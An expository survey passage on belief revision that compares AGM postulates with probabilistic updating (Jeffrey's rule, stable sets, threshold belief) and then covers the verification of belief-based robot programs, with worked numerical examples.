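A person in a burning building who finds that the panic button is broken has to give up something she believed. The AGM model gives rules for revising all-or-nothing beliefs, while Bayes' rule and its relatives give rules for updating credences. If an agent has both beliefs and credences, revising its beliefs directly should give the same result as updating its credences and then deriving its beliefs from them. The results often differ, and researchers disagree about which method should take priority.

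### The AGM postulates

The AGM model has eight postulates for revising a belief set by a new sentence. Six of them are basic:

- **Closure:** the result is again a belief set, so it contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** the agent believes the new sentence.
- **Inclusion:** the agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs together with the new sentence.
- **Preservation:** if the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.
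- **Consistency:** the result is consistent unless the new sentence is itself a contradiction.
- **Equivalence:** logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.

The other two, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, apply the ideas behind Inclusion and Preservation to conjunctions. Revising by "*p* and *q*" should give the same result as revising by *p* and then simply adding *q*, as long as *q* is consistent with what the agent believes after learning *p*.

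Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991 that a revision method satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it comes from an ordering of possible worlds by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When it learns a sentence, it considers only the worlds where that sentence is true, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of those. For example, a robot might rank cupboard A as the most plausible place for the mug, B next, and C and D equal last. It believes that the mug is in A. If it learns that A is empty, it believes that the mug is in B. If it learns that A and B are both empty, it believes that the mug is in C or D, but not which one.

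Almeida and Casals point out that the AGM theory gives programmers little guidance on how to get the ordering from users, experts or data. They add that AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can carry it out quickly in every case.

### Repeated revision

An ordering determines what the agent believes after one piece of news, but the agent then needs a new ordering for the next piece. The AGM postulates hardly restrict how the new ordering handles news that contradicts the agent's new beliefs. For example, once the robot believes that the mug is in B, the postulates allow it to rank A, C and D in any order behind B, however it ranked them before.

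Darwiche and Pearl (1997) therefore defined revision as an operation on the whole epistemic state, which includes the ordering. They proposed four further postulates for an agent that receives one report and then another:

- **DP1:** if the later report implies the earlier one, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had received only the later one.
- **DP2:** the same is true if the later report contradicts the earlier one.
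- **DP3:** if the agent would believe a sentence after the later report alone, hearing that sentence beforehand does not stop it from believing it.
- **DP4:** if the later report alone would not make the agent reject a sentence, hearing that sentence beforehand does not make it do so.

The worlds where the earlier report is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where it is false. A world where it is true never drops in the ordering relative to one where it is false.

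DP2 is the most doubtful of these. *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, by Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues, illustrates a standard objection using a report that joins a thousand separate claims. If a warehouse robot receives a stock list of this kind and then finds that the first entry is wrong, DP2 requires it to hold the beliefs it would have had without the list, even though the other 999 entries may be correct.

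The AGM postulates imply that learning something you already believe leaves your beliefs unchanged. Friedman and Halpern reply that the news may still make the belief firmer. Suppose an agent believes both *p* and *q*, and is surer of *q*. If it learns that at least one of them is false, it gives up *p*. If someone had confirmed *p* beforehand, it might have given up *q* instead. Confirmation can therefore affect a later revision even when it doesn't change which sentences the agent believes.

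### Certainty that conditioning cannot undo

Credences are an obvious way to represent firmness, but ordinary conditioning cannot withdraw a certainty that proves false, as in the case of Zoe and the recorded clucking. The agent may not even have had evidence for that certainty. *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change* gives the example of a coin toss. People normally give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and do not consider that the coin might land on its edge, so that possibility has probability 0. If the coin does land on its edge, they readily believe it. Conditioning cannot produce that change because it would have to divide by zero.

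This was a serious obstacle for early attempts to combine AGM revision with probability, in which an agent believed exactly the statements to which it gave probability 1. Any news that contradicted a belief therefore had probability 0. *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, by Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, discusses one way around this, which the philosopher David Lewis called imaging. Imaging moves each world's probability to the closest world in which the new sentence is true. In the coin example, the 0.5 on heads and the 0.5 on tails both move to the edge, giving it probability 1. But someone has to specify which worlds are closest, and in its basic form imaging still makes the agent certain of whatever it learns.

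Jeffrey's rule avoids the problem by never making the agent certain in the first place. The agent gives the new sentence φ a credence *s*, and each world *w* gets a new probability P′(*w*):

- if φ is true in *w*, P′(*w*) = *s* × P(*w*) / P(φ);
- if φ is false in *w*, P′(*w*) = (1 − *s*) × P(*w*) / (1 − P(φ)).

The probabilities of the worlds where φ is true keep the same ratios to one another, and so do those of the worlds where φ is false. Suppose the muffled noise raises Zoe's credence that there is a hen to 0.9, and she then finds a recorder by the wall, which lowers it to 0.2.

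| World | At first | After the noise | After finding the recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen and dog | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Hen, no dog | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Dog, no hen | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Her credence in a dog falls from 0.4 to 0.24 and then rises to 0.52.

Zhuang and colleagues show that conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and imaging all satisfy the six basic AGM postulates when the agent's beliefs are statements about probabilities, such as "the chance of rain is 0.4". So probability and AGM do not conflict in general. Conflicts arise when the agent also has all-or-nothing beliefs about the rain itself, held at a credence below 1.

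### Raising a credence until it becomes a belief

Delgrande and colleagues presented a method for agents whose beliefs are less than certain at a 2025 conference. It represents an agent's epistemic state as a probability distribution that gives every world a probability above 0. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of the smallest stable set. A set is stable if each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

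The plausibility ordering comes from the same distribution. Its top level is the smallest stable set. The next level is the smallest stable set among the remaining worlds, where each world in the set is again compared with whatever is left over. Repeating this sorts all the worlds into levels, and revising with the resulting ordering satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

That gives the agent's new beliefs, but it also needs new credences to match. Delgrande and colleagues apply Jeffrey's rule to the new sentence φ with a value *s* below 1, and look for an *s* that makes the most plausible φ-worlds the new smallest stable set. Call that set of worlds M, and its least probable world *m*. After the update, *m* has probability *s* × P(*m*) / P(φ), and everything outside M has 1 − *s* × P(M) / P(φ). For M to be stable, the former must be greater, which means that

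*s* > P(φ) / (P(*m*) + P(M)).

M must also be the smallest stable set. So for every smaller non-empty set X inside M, with least probable world *x*,

*s* ≤ P(φ) / (P(*x*) + P(X)).

If *s* is too low, the agent does not come to believe φ. If *s* is too high, the agent believes φ but also comes to believe more than the AGM ordering allows.

### A patient with a sore back

Their example is about arthritis, which can cause a sore back and swollen fingers. The probability of arthritis is 0.1. A sore back has probability 0.75 with arthritis and 0.1 without it, and swollen fingers have probability 0.6 with arthritis and 0.05 without it. The two symptoms are independent given whether the patient has arthritis. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of arthritis, sore back and swollen fingers being present or absent.

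| Arthritis | Sore back | Swollen fingers | Probability at first | After learning "sore back", *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.7695 | 0.092 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.0855 | 0.466 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.0405 | 0.005 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.03 | 0.164 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.0045 | 0.025 |

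At first, the world with none of the three conditions is a stable set by itself, because its probability of 0.7695 is greater than the 0.2305 total for all the other worlds. The agent therefore believes that the patient has no arthritis, no sore back and no swollen fingers. The next four worlds in the table form the second level, but only narrowly, since the least probable of them has probability 0.03 and the three worlds below total 0.0295.

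The agent then learns that the patient has a sore back, which had a probability of 0.165. The most plausible worlds with a sore back are the three on the second level, with a total probability of 0.1605. The lower limit for *s* is 0.165 / (0.03 + 0.1605), or about 0.866. The strictest upper limit comes from the two most probable of the three, and is 0.165 / (0.045 + 0.1305), or about 0.94. Delgrande and colleagues choose 0.9. The agent now believes, with a credence of about 0.875, that the patient has a sore back and either has arthritis or does not have swollen fingers. Its credence in arthritis has risen from 0.1 to 0.41, and it no longer has a belief either way about arthritis.

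The agent can also take the new belief back. Suppose it learns that the record of a sore back was a clerical error. The most plausible world without a sore back is again the one with none of the conditions, and any *s* above about 0.54 makes that world a stable set by itself. The agent then returns to its original beliefs, which it could not do by conditioning if it had become certain of the sore back.

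The result depends heavily on *s*, though. Applying the same two conditions to smaller sets of worlds gives the following beliefs.

| Value of *s* | What the agent believes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.866 | Not that the patient has a sore back |
| Above 0.866, up to 0.940 | Sore back, and arthritis or no swollen fingers |
| Above 0.940, up to 0.965 | Sore back, and arthritis exactly if the fingers are swollen |
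| Above 0.965 | Sore back, no arthritis, no swollen fingers |

Oddly, the agent in the table comes closer to believing that the patient has no arthritis as it becomes surer of the sore back, which is evidence for arthritis. At *s* = 0.975 it holds this belief, although its credence in arthritis is 0.44. This is partly because Delgrande and colleagues set the stability threshold at one half, for simplicity and because it gives the agent the most beliefs. A higher threshold would make the agent more cautious.

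### When no value works

Sometimes no *s* meets both conditions. Suppose a robot thinks a mug is in cupboard A with probability 0.5 and in cupboards B and C with probability 0.25 each. The only stable set contains all three, so the robot has no belief about where the mug is. It then learns that the mug is not in C. Under AGM, it would now believe "A or B" and nothing stronger. For "A or B" to be stable, *s* must be above 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.75, but for A alone not to be stable, *s* must be at most 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

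Delgrande and colleagues drop the upper limit and keep the lower one, which some *s* below 1 always meets. At *s* = 0.8 the probabilities become 0.53, 0.27 and 0.2, and the robot believes that the mug is in A. This violates Inclusion, because "it is in A" does not follow from the robot's old beliefs together with "it is not in C". Superexpansion can fail for the same reason. Success, Preservation and the remaining postulates still hold, once amended so that an agent ignores a contradiction instead of believing everything. Delgrande and colleagues suggest that Inclusion may be too strict for an agent with probabilities. The example supports them, because the robot already considered A twice as likely as B, and only the chance of C kept it from believing that the mug was in A.

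The postulates for repeated revision also need weakening. For example, suppose four very unlikely worlds have probabilities in the proportions 45, 25, 20 and 10, and the new sentence is false only in the world with 25. Before the revision, the worlds with 45, 25 and 20 are on one level. A revision with *s* = 0.9 changes the proportions to about 54, 10, 24 and 12. The world with 54 now outweighs the other three together and moves to a higher level of its own. It therefore ranks above the world that had 20, although the two were equally plausible before and the sentence is true in both. Darwiche and Pearl's condition on the ordering rules this out. Delgrande and colleagues prove a weaker version of the conditions behind DP1, DP2 and DP3, under which a strict ranking may become a tie but never reverse. They do not prove a version for DP4.

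Flaminio and colleagues (2026) found another problem that arises when the agent learns something it already believes. Suppose the mug has probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being in cupboards A, B, C and D. The robot believes with credence 0.9 that the mug is not in D. If someone tells it that the mug is not in D, the two conditions allow any *s* above about 0.82 and up to 0.9. Every allowed value below 0.9 makes the robot less sure of what it has just heard.

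Their alternative leaves the credences alone if the agent already believes the sentence. Otherwise, it divides the possible values of *s* into a finite series of intervals, each with its own resulting beliefs, as in the table for the patient. It then sets *s* to the midpoint of the lowest interval in which the agent believes the new sentence. For the three cupboards this interval runs from 0.75 to 1, so *s* is 0.875 and the robot believes that the mug is in A. The method gives an answer for every consistent sentence, but Inclusion and Superexpansion still fail in general. No evidence about the mug determines the midpoint, which Flaminio and colleagues describe as a compromise between changing as little as possible and being as confident as possible in the new beliefs.

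A fixed belief threshold does not solve the problem either. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) derives a rule close to Jeffrey's, in which the agent raises the new sentence's probability to exactly the threshold if it is below it, and otherwise changes nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent in the medical example would accept "sore back" at 0.9 and deny, at 0.975, that the patient has a sore back and swollen fingers without arthritis. It would not accept the conjunction of these two beliefs, which has a probability of only 0.875. Flaminio and colleagues restate the condition under which the revised beliefs are closed under consequence when the sentence is new to the agent. Whenever they are closed, the agent believes only the new sentence and what follows from it.

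### What the evidence determines

The methods of Delgrande and colleagues and of Flaminio and colleagues assume that the agent comes to believe the sentence, and then choose a credence that fits. This reverses the Bayesian order, in which the strength of the evidence determines the credence, and whether the agent believes the sentence follows from that credence.

Delgrande, in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* (2012), had earlier studied the Bayesian version. A sensor reports whether a light is on, and gives the right answer with probability *q*. The agent conditions on the report, not on the light being on, so by Bayes' rule its new credence in φ is

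*q* × P(φ) / (*q* × P(φ) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − P(φ))).

If the sensor is 80% reliable and the agent starts at 0.5, one report raises its credence to 0.8 and a second, independent one raises it to about 0.94. In Jeffrey's rule, by contrast, *s* is the credence the agent ends up with, not the strength of the evidence, so an agent that sets its credence to 0.8 twice stays at 0.8.

Delgrande's agent takes just enough of the most probable worlds for their total probability to reach a confidence level, such as 0.9, and believes whatever is true in all of them. In one example with three statements *a*, *b* and *c*, the agent has no beliefs at first. After one 80% reliable report of *a* it believes only "*a* or *b*", and after two it believes *a*. The Success postulate therefore fails for a single report but holds after enough repetitions. Few of the other AGM postulates hold, and only one of Darwiche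 and Pearl's does.

The same calculation gives the report reliability implied by the chosen value of *s* in the medical example. A single report moves the agent from 0.165 to between 0.866 and 0.94 only if the report is between about 97% and 98.8% reliable. A 90% reliable report moves the agent only to 0.64, and it does not come to believe that the patient has a sore back. A second, independent report of the same reliability takes it to 0.941, just above the upper limit. The agent then believes that the patient has arthritis exactly if the fingers are swollen, which is more than the AGM postulates allow. Neither one nor two such reports therefore give the agent the beliefs that AGM revision requires.

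One defense of Delgrande and colleagues is that AGM revision begins only once the agent has accepted a sentence, and that how it came to accept it is a separate matter. Friedman and Halpern allow this reading but note that it is easy to forget how much it assumes, because observing something is often not enough for accepting it. A designer who applied the 2025 method to raw sensor readings would treat a 60% reliable sensor and a 99% reliable one alike. The designer can still use the limits on *s* to work out how reliable a sensor must be before a single reading should change the agent's beliefs.

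### Conditioning first, believing afterwards

Another option is to give up the AGM postulates and let the credences determine everything. Kelly and Lin said that a method for revising beliefs "tracks" conditioning if it always gives the same beliefs as conditioning the credences and then applying the agent's rule for getting beliefs from them. As Mierzewski reports, they proved that under plausible assumptions no AGM method does this. In the patient example, if the agent conditions on the sore back with certainty, the smallest stable set contains only the world with no arthritis and no swollen fingers, whose probability is now about 0.52. AGM revision, by contrast, leaves arthritis open.

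Mierzewski studies the method that conditions and then takes the smallest stable set. It tracks conditioning by definition, and he identifies exactly which patterns of revision it can produce. No ordering of worlds by plausibility generates these patterns, so a designer who wants a purely qualitative method has to use a more complicated structure. The method also fails at reasoning by cases. The robot in the earlier example stopped believing that the mug was in A when its designer added a variable for the hall light. It will believe this again whether it learns that the light is on or that it is off. The robot already knows this, yet it does not now believe that the mug is in A.

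### Which principles survive

Goodman and Salow ask which of the five AGM principles they tested on threshold belief are correct, and whether their own account of belief agrees with the answer. The table compares plain threshold belief (with a threshold above about 0.62), their account, and Lin and Kelly's account, which compares answers one by one. The last two columns assume that new information can only rule answers out, without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain.

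| Principle | Threshold | Goodman and Salow | Lin and Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News compatible with your beliefs does not remove any | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| News compatible with your beliefs does not reverse any | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Learning what you already believe does not add beliefs | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Learning what you already believe does not remove any | Fails | Holds | Holds |
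| Learning what you already believe does not reverse any | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The example of a coin tossed until it lands heads showed why news compatible with your beliefs may still remove one of them. *Belief revision normalized*, by Goodman and Salow, gives a more scientific example. A bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. You draw balls one at a time and put each one back. After enough draws, a red ball finally justifies you in believing that the bag has more red balls than black. Suppose the next ball is black. That is compatible with everything you believed, since a black ball is no surprise even from a bag with six red ones. But a red draw multiplies the odds in favour of the red-biased bag by 1.2 and a black draw multiplies them by 0.8, so together they leave the odds at 0.96 times what they were. You did not believe that the bag was biased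 before those two draws, so you should not believe it now.

This is a strong argument against Preservation. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that drawing balls can ever justify a belief about the bag, but that would rule out much ordinary science.

Learning what one already believes can also add beliefs. At a threshold of 0.99, Goodman and Salow's agent believes that the first heads will come within seven tosses. If an observer confirms this, the probability that heads came within six rises to 126/127, or about 0.992, and the agent comes to believe that too. The robot that came to believe "A" on hearing "not C" went beyond its evidence in a similar way.

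The assumption behind the last two columns is not always reasonable. Before watching 100 fair coin tosses, you can sensibly believe that there will be no more than 90 heads, relative to the question of how many heads there will be. If the first toss is tails, 49 heads becomes more probable than 51, although neither is ruled out. To meet the assumption, you would have to ask for the exact sequence of heads and tails, but all sequences are equally probable, so you would have no beliefs about the result. Without the assumption, evidence compatible with a belief can even reverse it. The deck in the earlier example has a 10% chance of consisting only of aces of spades. If you ask only whether it is ordinary, at a threshold of 0.85, you believe that it is. If you then draw an ace of spades, which an ordinary deck also contains, the probability of the trick deck rises to about 0.852, and you now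 believe you have the trick deck.

In the later work, Goodman and Salow also describe cases where learning something you already believe seems to make you lose another belief. The only principle left without exceptions is that such learning should not reverse a belief. They recommend looking for idealized conditions under which stronger principles hold, rather than principles that always hold.

*Belief revision revised* (Pearson 2025) argues against a principle called Anticipation, which states that if you would not be justified in believing *p* after learning *e*, nor after learning that *e* is false, then you are not justified in believing *p* now. In the paper's counterexample, which also appears in Pearson's *Belief is Messy*, you believe that a coin will not land the same way a certain number of times in a row. You must give up this belief once you see the first toss, whichever way the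 coin lands.

Suppose a fair coin will be tossed seven times, and you rule out any possibility with a probability below 0.01. At the start, seven heads and seven tails each have a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008, so you rule out both. If the first toss is heads, the probability of seven heads doubles to 1/64, or about 0.016, and you can no longer rule it out. If it is tails, the same happens to seven tails. Pearson's theory rests on the idea that you may rule out a possibility exactly when it is improbable enough.

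Oddly, the belief that the tosses will not all be the same has a probability of 63/64 both before and after the first toss, so a plain threshold gives the same result at both times. So does the simpler version of Goodman and Salow's rule, if the possible answers are seven heads, seven tails and a mixture. The counterexample also depends on treating seven heads and seven tails as two possibilities. Someone who treats "all the same" as one possibility gives it 1/64 from the start and never rules it out. The case is convincing only if there is a reason to prefer the finer division, and as with stable sets, a programmer would have to supply that reason.

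Defenders of the standard postulates have a more general reply to such cases. In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) argue that one alleged counterexample to a postulate for repeated revision fails to apply the theory in enough detail. This warning is useful, especially where a story leaves out what the agent learned about its sources, but it does not help much with the bag of balls, where the description includes every draw and the odds follow from the contents of the bags.

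Some disagreements about how to revise beliefs may have no single right answer. Pearson discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which you believe on separate grounds that the composer Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. You then learn that all three are compatriots. A cautious person would conclude that they are either all Italian or all French, while a bold one would conclude that they are all French, since that means giving up only one belief. Pearson argues that both responses are permissible and that the choice depends on temperament. Lin observes that most surveys treat theories of belief revision as accounts of perfect rationality, and that other readings lead to very different research programmes. If Pearson is right, a theory of perfect rationality cannot settle how an artificial agent should respond to this news, and the agent's designer has to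 decide how bold it should be.

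## Verifying programs that act on degrees of belief

A designer has to specify in a robot's program how bold the robot should be, usually as a threshold. For example, the program might let the robot grasp a vase only if its credence in "the gripper is wet" is below 0.024. Anyone putting such a robot to work will first want to know that the program does what it should.

Golog, a programming language for robots from the 1990s, lets a program test conditions against a logical model of the world. Belle and Levesque (2015), in *ALLEGRO*, objected that one cannot expect a robot with noisy sensors to know that a condition is true, know that it is false or know nothing about it. They replaced these tests with tests of the robot's own credences, and called the result belief-based programming. (An earlier kind of program had tested rank-like grades of belief instead of probabilities.)

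### A robot and a wall

Their main example is a robot that has to stop between 2 and 6 units from a wall. It starts out thinking that every distance from 2 to 12 units is equally likely. Its sonar readings scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 4 units, and its moves scatter around the intended length with a standard deviation of 1. The program is a loop:

1. Stop if the credence that the wall is between 2 and 6 units away is above 0.8.
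2. Otherwise, use the sonar until the credence that the distance is within 0.4 units of the current estimate is above 0.8.
3. Move so as to end up 4 units from the wall, going by the estimate, and return to step 1.

The software tracks credences by drawing 100,000 possible distances at random and giving each a weight. After a sonar reading, it multiplies each weight by how likely that reading would be at that distance. After a move, it shifts each distance by a separate random amount. The credence in a statement is the share of the total weight on distances where the statement is true, and it approaches the exact value as the sample grows. An earlier system by Belle and Levesque recalculated every credence from the starting situation, which became too slow for long programs.

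The thresholds in this program are harder to set than they look. If the sonar has a standard deviation of 4, the robot needs about 160 readings to pass the test in step 2. In the paper's sample run it passes after two, so the sonar in that run must be much more accurate. Step 1 has a different problem, because the robot always reaches it straight after a move. If the standard deviation of a move is 1, the credence is then about 0.94 and the program stops. If it is 4, the credence can never exceed 0.38, because even a perfectly aimed move misses by more than 2 units 62% of the time. The program then never stops, however good the sonar is. Belle and Levesque report finite running times for standard deviations of 4 and 10, probably because of the limited sample or a slightly different program, since exact credences would never pass the test. Checking the distance after using the sonar instead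 of after moving fixes this problem.

### Waiting for certainty

A test for certainty can be impossible to pass even if the robot doesn't move. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.5 that there is coffee in front of it, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, like the light sensor in Delgrande's example. Three positive readings raise its credence to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.985. Each reading only multiplies the odds by 4, so no number of readings can bring the credence to 1. A loop that waits for certainty may never end, while one that waits for 0.95 ends after three positive readings.

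On a real computer, the first loop might end because of a rounding error. In double-precision arithmetic, the robot's credence rounds to 1 after 27 positive readings in a row, and conditioning on later readings cannot lower it.

Usually some readings will be wrong. A negative reading cancels a positive one, so the robot needs three more positive readings than negative ones to reach a credence of 0.95. If there is coffee, this takes five readings on average. If there is none, its credence reaches 0.95 with probability 1/64, and otherwise the robot keeps sensing for ever while its credence falls towards 0. The loop therefore needs a second exit, for example at a credence below 0.05. With both exits the loop always ends, after about 4.8 readings on average, and the robot reaches the wrong conclusion with probability 1/65.

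### The coffee robot

Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, study in detail a program for a robot on a line that is looking for coffee at position 2. While its credence that it is at position 2 is below 1, the robot either moves east or uses its coffee sensor, and the program does not specify which. When the robot tries to move one unit east, it moves one or two units, with probability 0.5 each, and cannot tell which. The sensor is accurate. The robot is certain that it starts at position 0, but the designer knows only that it starts at 0 or somewhere to the west.

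Liu and Lakemeyer describe the robot in a logic called DSp, where a possible world settles what is true at the start and what would be true after every possible sequence of actions. The logic represents an unreliable action as several reliable ones that the robot cannot tell apart. For example, "move one unit and go one" and "move one unit and go two" are separate actions, each with a likelihood of 0.5, and the robot knows only that it did one of them. The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its actions.

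Two sequences are indistinguishable to the robot if they contain the same intended moves and the same sensor readings in the same order. To find the robot's credence in a statement, one pairs every world with every sequence that the robot cannot distinguish from the actual one. Each pair's weight is the world's weight times the likelihood of the sequence in that world. The credence is the share of the total weight on pairs where the statement is true.

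| What the robot has done | Its credences about its position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 for certain |
| Moved once | 1 or 2, with 0.5 each |
| Moved once and sensed coffee | 2 for certain |
| Moved once and sensed no coffee | 1 for certain |
| Moved twice without sensing | 2 with 0.25, 3 with 0.5, 4 with 0.25 |

An epistemic state in DSp is a set of probability distributions over worlds. The robot has a credence of 0.4 in a statement only if every distribution in the set assigns that statement a probability of 0.4. With a single distribution, the robot would have an exact credence in every statement and would know what that credence was. Liu and Lakemeyer find this counterintuitive, and it does seem unreasonable to expect an exact credence about tomorrow's weather from a robot that has never considered it. In their programs, however, the robot's knowledge base has to specify a single distribution,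 because the method they use to update credences works only for single distributions. Extending the method to sets is an open problem.

### Certainty about the wrong thing

Liu and Lakemeyer also require the robot to have the right theory of how its actions and sensors work. Otherwise the sensor might produce a reading that the robot considers impossible, and its beliefs would become inconsistent. Their example shows that this requirement is not enough. Suppose the robot starts at −1 and moves one unit three times. It is now at position 2, next to the coffee, but it is certain that it is somewhere from 3 to 6. If it uses its sensor, it gives the reading "coffee" probability 0, and conditioning on that reading means dividing by zero. By the definitions of DSp, the robot then has no credence value for any statement. The tests "credence below 1" and "credence equal to 1" both fail, so the program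 can neither continue nor finish.

*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) uses an earlier version of the example, in which the robot wrongly believes its sensor is accurate. The sensor actually reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 one unit away. After its first move, the robot has credences of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in positions 0, 1 and 2. If the sensor now reports coffee, the robot's mistake leads it to raise its credence in position 2 to 1, whereas a robot that understood its sensor would raise it to 0.8.

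That program's second fault is the same as the wall robot's. It tests for certainty only after a move, and each move in this version covers either zero or one unit with equal probability. After a move, no position can have a credence above 0.5, so the loop never ends. The 2025 program avoids this by testing after every action.

### Stating what the program should do

Liu and Lakemeyer write the properties they want to check in a variant of PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. They give two examples:

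- **P1:** the probability is at least 0.5 that within two steps the robot is certain it has reached the coffee. In symbols, P≥0.5[F≤2 B(position = 2 : 1)].
- **P2:** with probability 1, the robot is eventually certain that it has reached the coffee. In symbols, P=1[F B(position = 2 : 1)].

F means "eventually", and F≤2 means "within two steps". The formulas contain two kinds of probability. B is the robot's credence, which depends only on what it believes and has observed. P is the chance that a run of the program turns out a certain way, which depends on the actual world. Neither can replace the other. In P2, for instance, P measures how often the robot becomes certain, not how certain it is.

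The program leaves some choices to the robot, which can base them only on what it observes. A property counts as true only if it holds for every way the robot could make these choices and for every starting position the designer allows. Both properties fail this standard because the robot could stay at position 0 and use its sensor forever.

Knowing how well the robot could do is more useful. If it starts at 0, its best two steps are to move and then sense, which makes it certain with probability 0.5. Given unlimited time, it should sense after every move. It then finds the coffee if its first move takes it two units (probability 0.5) or its first two moves take it one unit each (probability 0.25), for a total probability of 0.75. Otherwise it moves from 1 to 3 and can't go back, because the program has no action for moving west. P2 therefore fails whatever the robot chooses. Liu and Lakemeyer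 say that the framework can't express whether some good way of choosing exists.

### What an algorithm can decide

Verifying a program means deciding whether a property holds for it. Other researchers had proved that an algorithm can do this for Golog programs without probabilities if actions have only local effects. An action has local effects if the new value it produces is one of its own parameters, though whether the action works may depend on a condition. For example, setting a lift to level 3 has a local effect, even if it works only when the power is on. Switching the power on is simpler still, because it has the same result in any situation. The coffee robot's move is not local, because the new position depends on the old one.

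Liu and Lakemeyer asked whether the same restriction helps when programs test degrees of belief. One can then restrict two parts of the action description, the effects of actions and the likelihoods of their outcomes.

| Effects of actions | Likelihoods of outcomes | Properties | Can an algorithm verify every such program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every situation | May depend on the situation | All | No |
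| Local | The same in every situation | All | No |
| The same in every situation | The same in every situation | All | Unknown |
| Any | May depend on the situation | Only with a fixed number of steps | Yes |

These results already assume that the logic has no arithmetic beyond addition and multiplication, that each action has finitely many possible outcomes, and that the robot initially considers finitely many possibilities.

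The proof for the first row uses the same undecidable question about probabilistic automata as the proof for knowing how. The program imitates an automaton, and the robot's credence that the automaton is in an accepting state equals the actual probability that it is. An algorithm that could check whether the credence always stays below ξ would therefore also decide that question. For the second row, Liu and Lakemeyer use automata in which only one transition is random, with two equally likely results. One fair coin toss that the program can repeat is thus enough to make verification undecidable.

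The programs in the second and third rows have no sensors, because a sensor whose readings had the same likelihood in every situation would be useless. The problem's undecidability therefore does not come from noisy sensing. For the third row, Liu and Lakemeyer conjecture that programs can imitate only some probabilistic automata, so the proof would work only if the problem is undecidable for that smaller class.

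This is a serious drawback of using degrees of belief, because the restriction that makes yes-or-no programs verifiable is not enough for programs that use them. But it rules out only a method that works for every program in a class, not a proof that one particular program is safe.

The problem becomes decidable if the property has a fixed time limit, as P1 does. Only finitely many sequences of actions then matter. There may be infinitely many possible starting worlds, but one can sort them into finitely many types, according to which of the relevant conditions hold after each of these sequences. For the coffee robot and P1, there are three types, in which the robot starts at 0, at −1 or further west. Each type gives a finite partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that sees its situation only partly. Existing programs such as PRISM can check these models.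 The designer has to choose the time limit, and a program that passes the check may still fail after that limit.

### Working backwards from the goal

*Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for checking properties without a time limit. It checks claims of the form "the probability of ever reaching the goal is at most τ", whatever choices the robot makes. It first works out where the goal already holds, then the highest probability of reaching it within one step, then within two, and so on. At each stage it groups worlds by logical formulas, so it can handle infinitely many worlds. If the highest probability exceeds τ, the claim is false and the method stops. If it reaches a preset number of steps first, it returns "unknown".

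In one version of the coffee robot example, a move takes the robot one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The claim tested is that the probability of the robot becoming certain it has reached the coffee is at most 0.1. The highest probability is 0 with no steps or one step, and 0.2 with two, so the claim is false.

The method can never confirm a claim. For example, the robot jumps over the coffee with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the claim that its chance of success is at most 0.9 is true, but the method would return "unknown" however long it ran.

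It also takes much more computation with each added step. If there are *n* plans for the remaining steps, *n* plans begin with a move and *n*² begin with sensing, because the robot can continue differently after each of the two readings. The number of plans grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four steps, and would be over three million after the fifth. Simplifying the formulas cut the 1,806 to 132, but increased the time for four steps from half a second to more than five minutes. Both versions ran out of memory at five steps.

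### Proving one program safe

More recent work has mostly looked for kinds of program or environment in which the problem is easier. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) comes from research on programming languages instead of robotics. Its language, pBLIMP, lets a program branch on the probability of something it cannot observe and loop without a limit. A programmer can prove facts about such a loop with an invariant, a bound that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Someone has to find a suitable invariant, but a proof then covers every possible series of observations.

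Their example is a patient who has a disease with probability 0.9. In each round the patient takes a medicine that cures the disease with probability 0.25, and then a test that is right 95% of the time. The program discharges the patient once the probability of disease is at most *q*. The first dose lowers that probability to 0.675. A positive test then raises it to about 0.975, and a negative test lowers it to about 0.099. One negative test is enough for discharge with *q* = 0.1, but with *q* = 0.05 the patient needs a second round. With *q* = 0, the treatment would never end, as with the sensor that is right 80% of the time.

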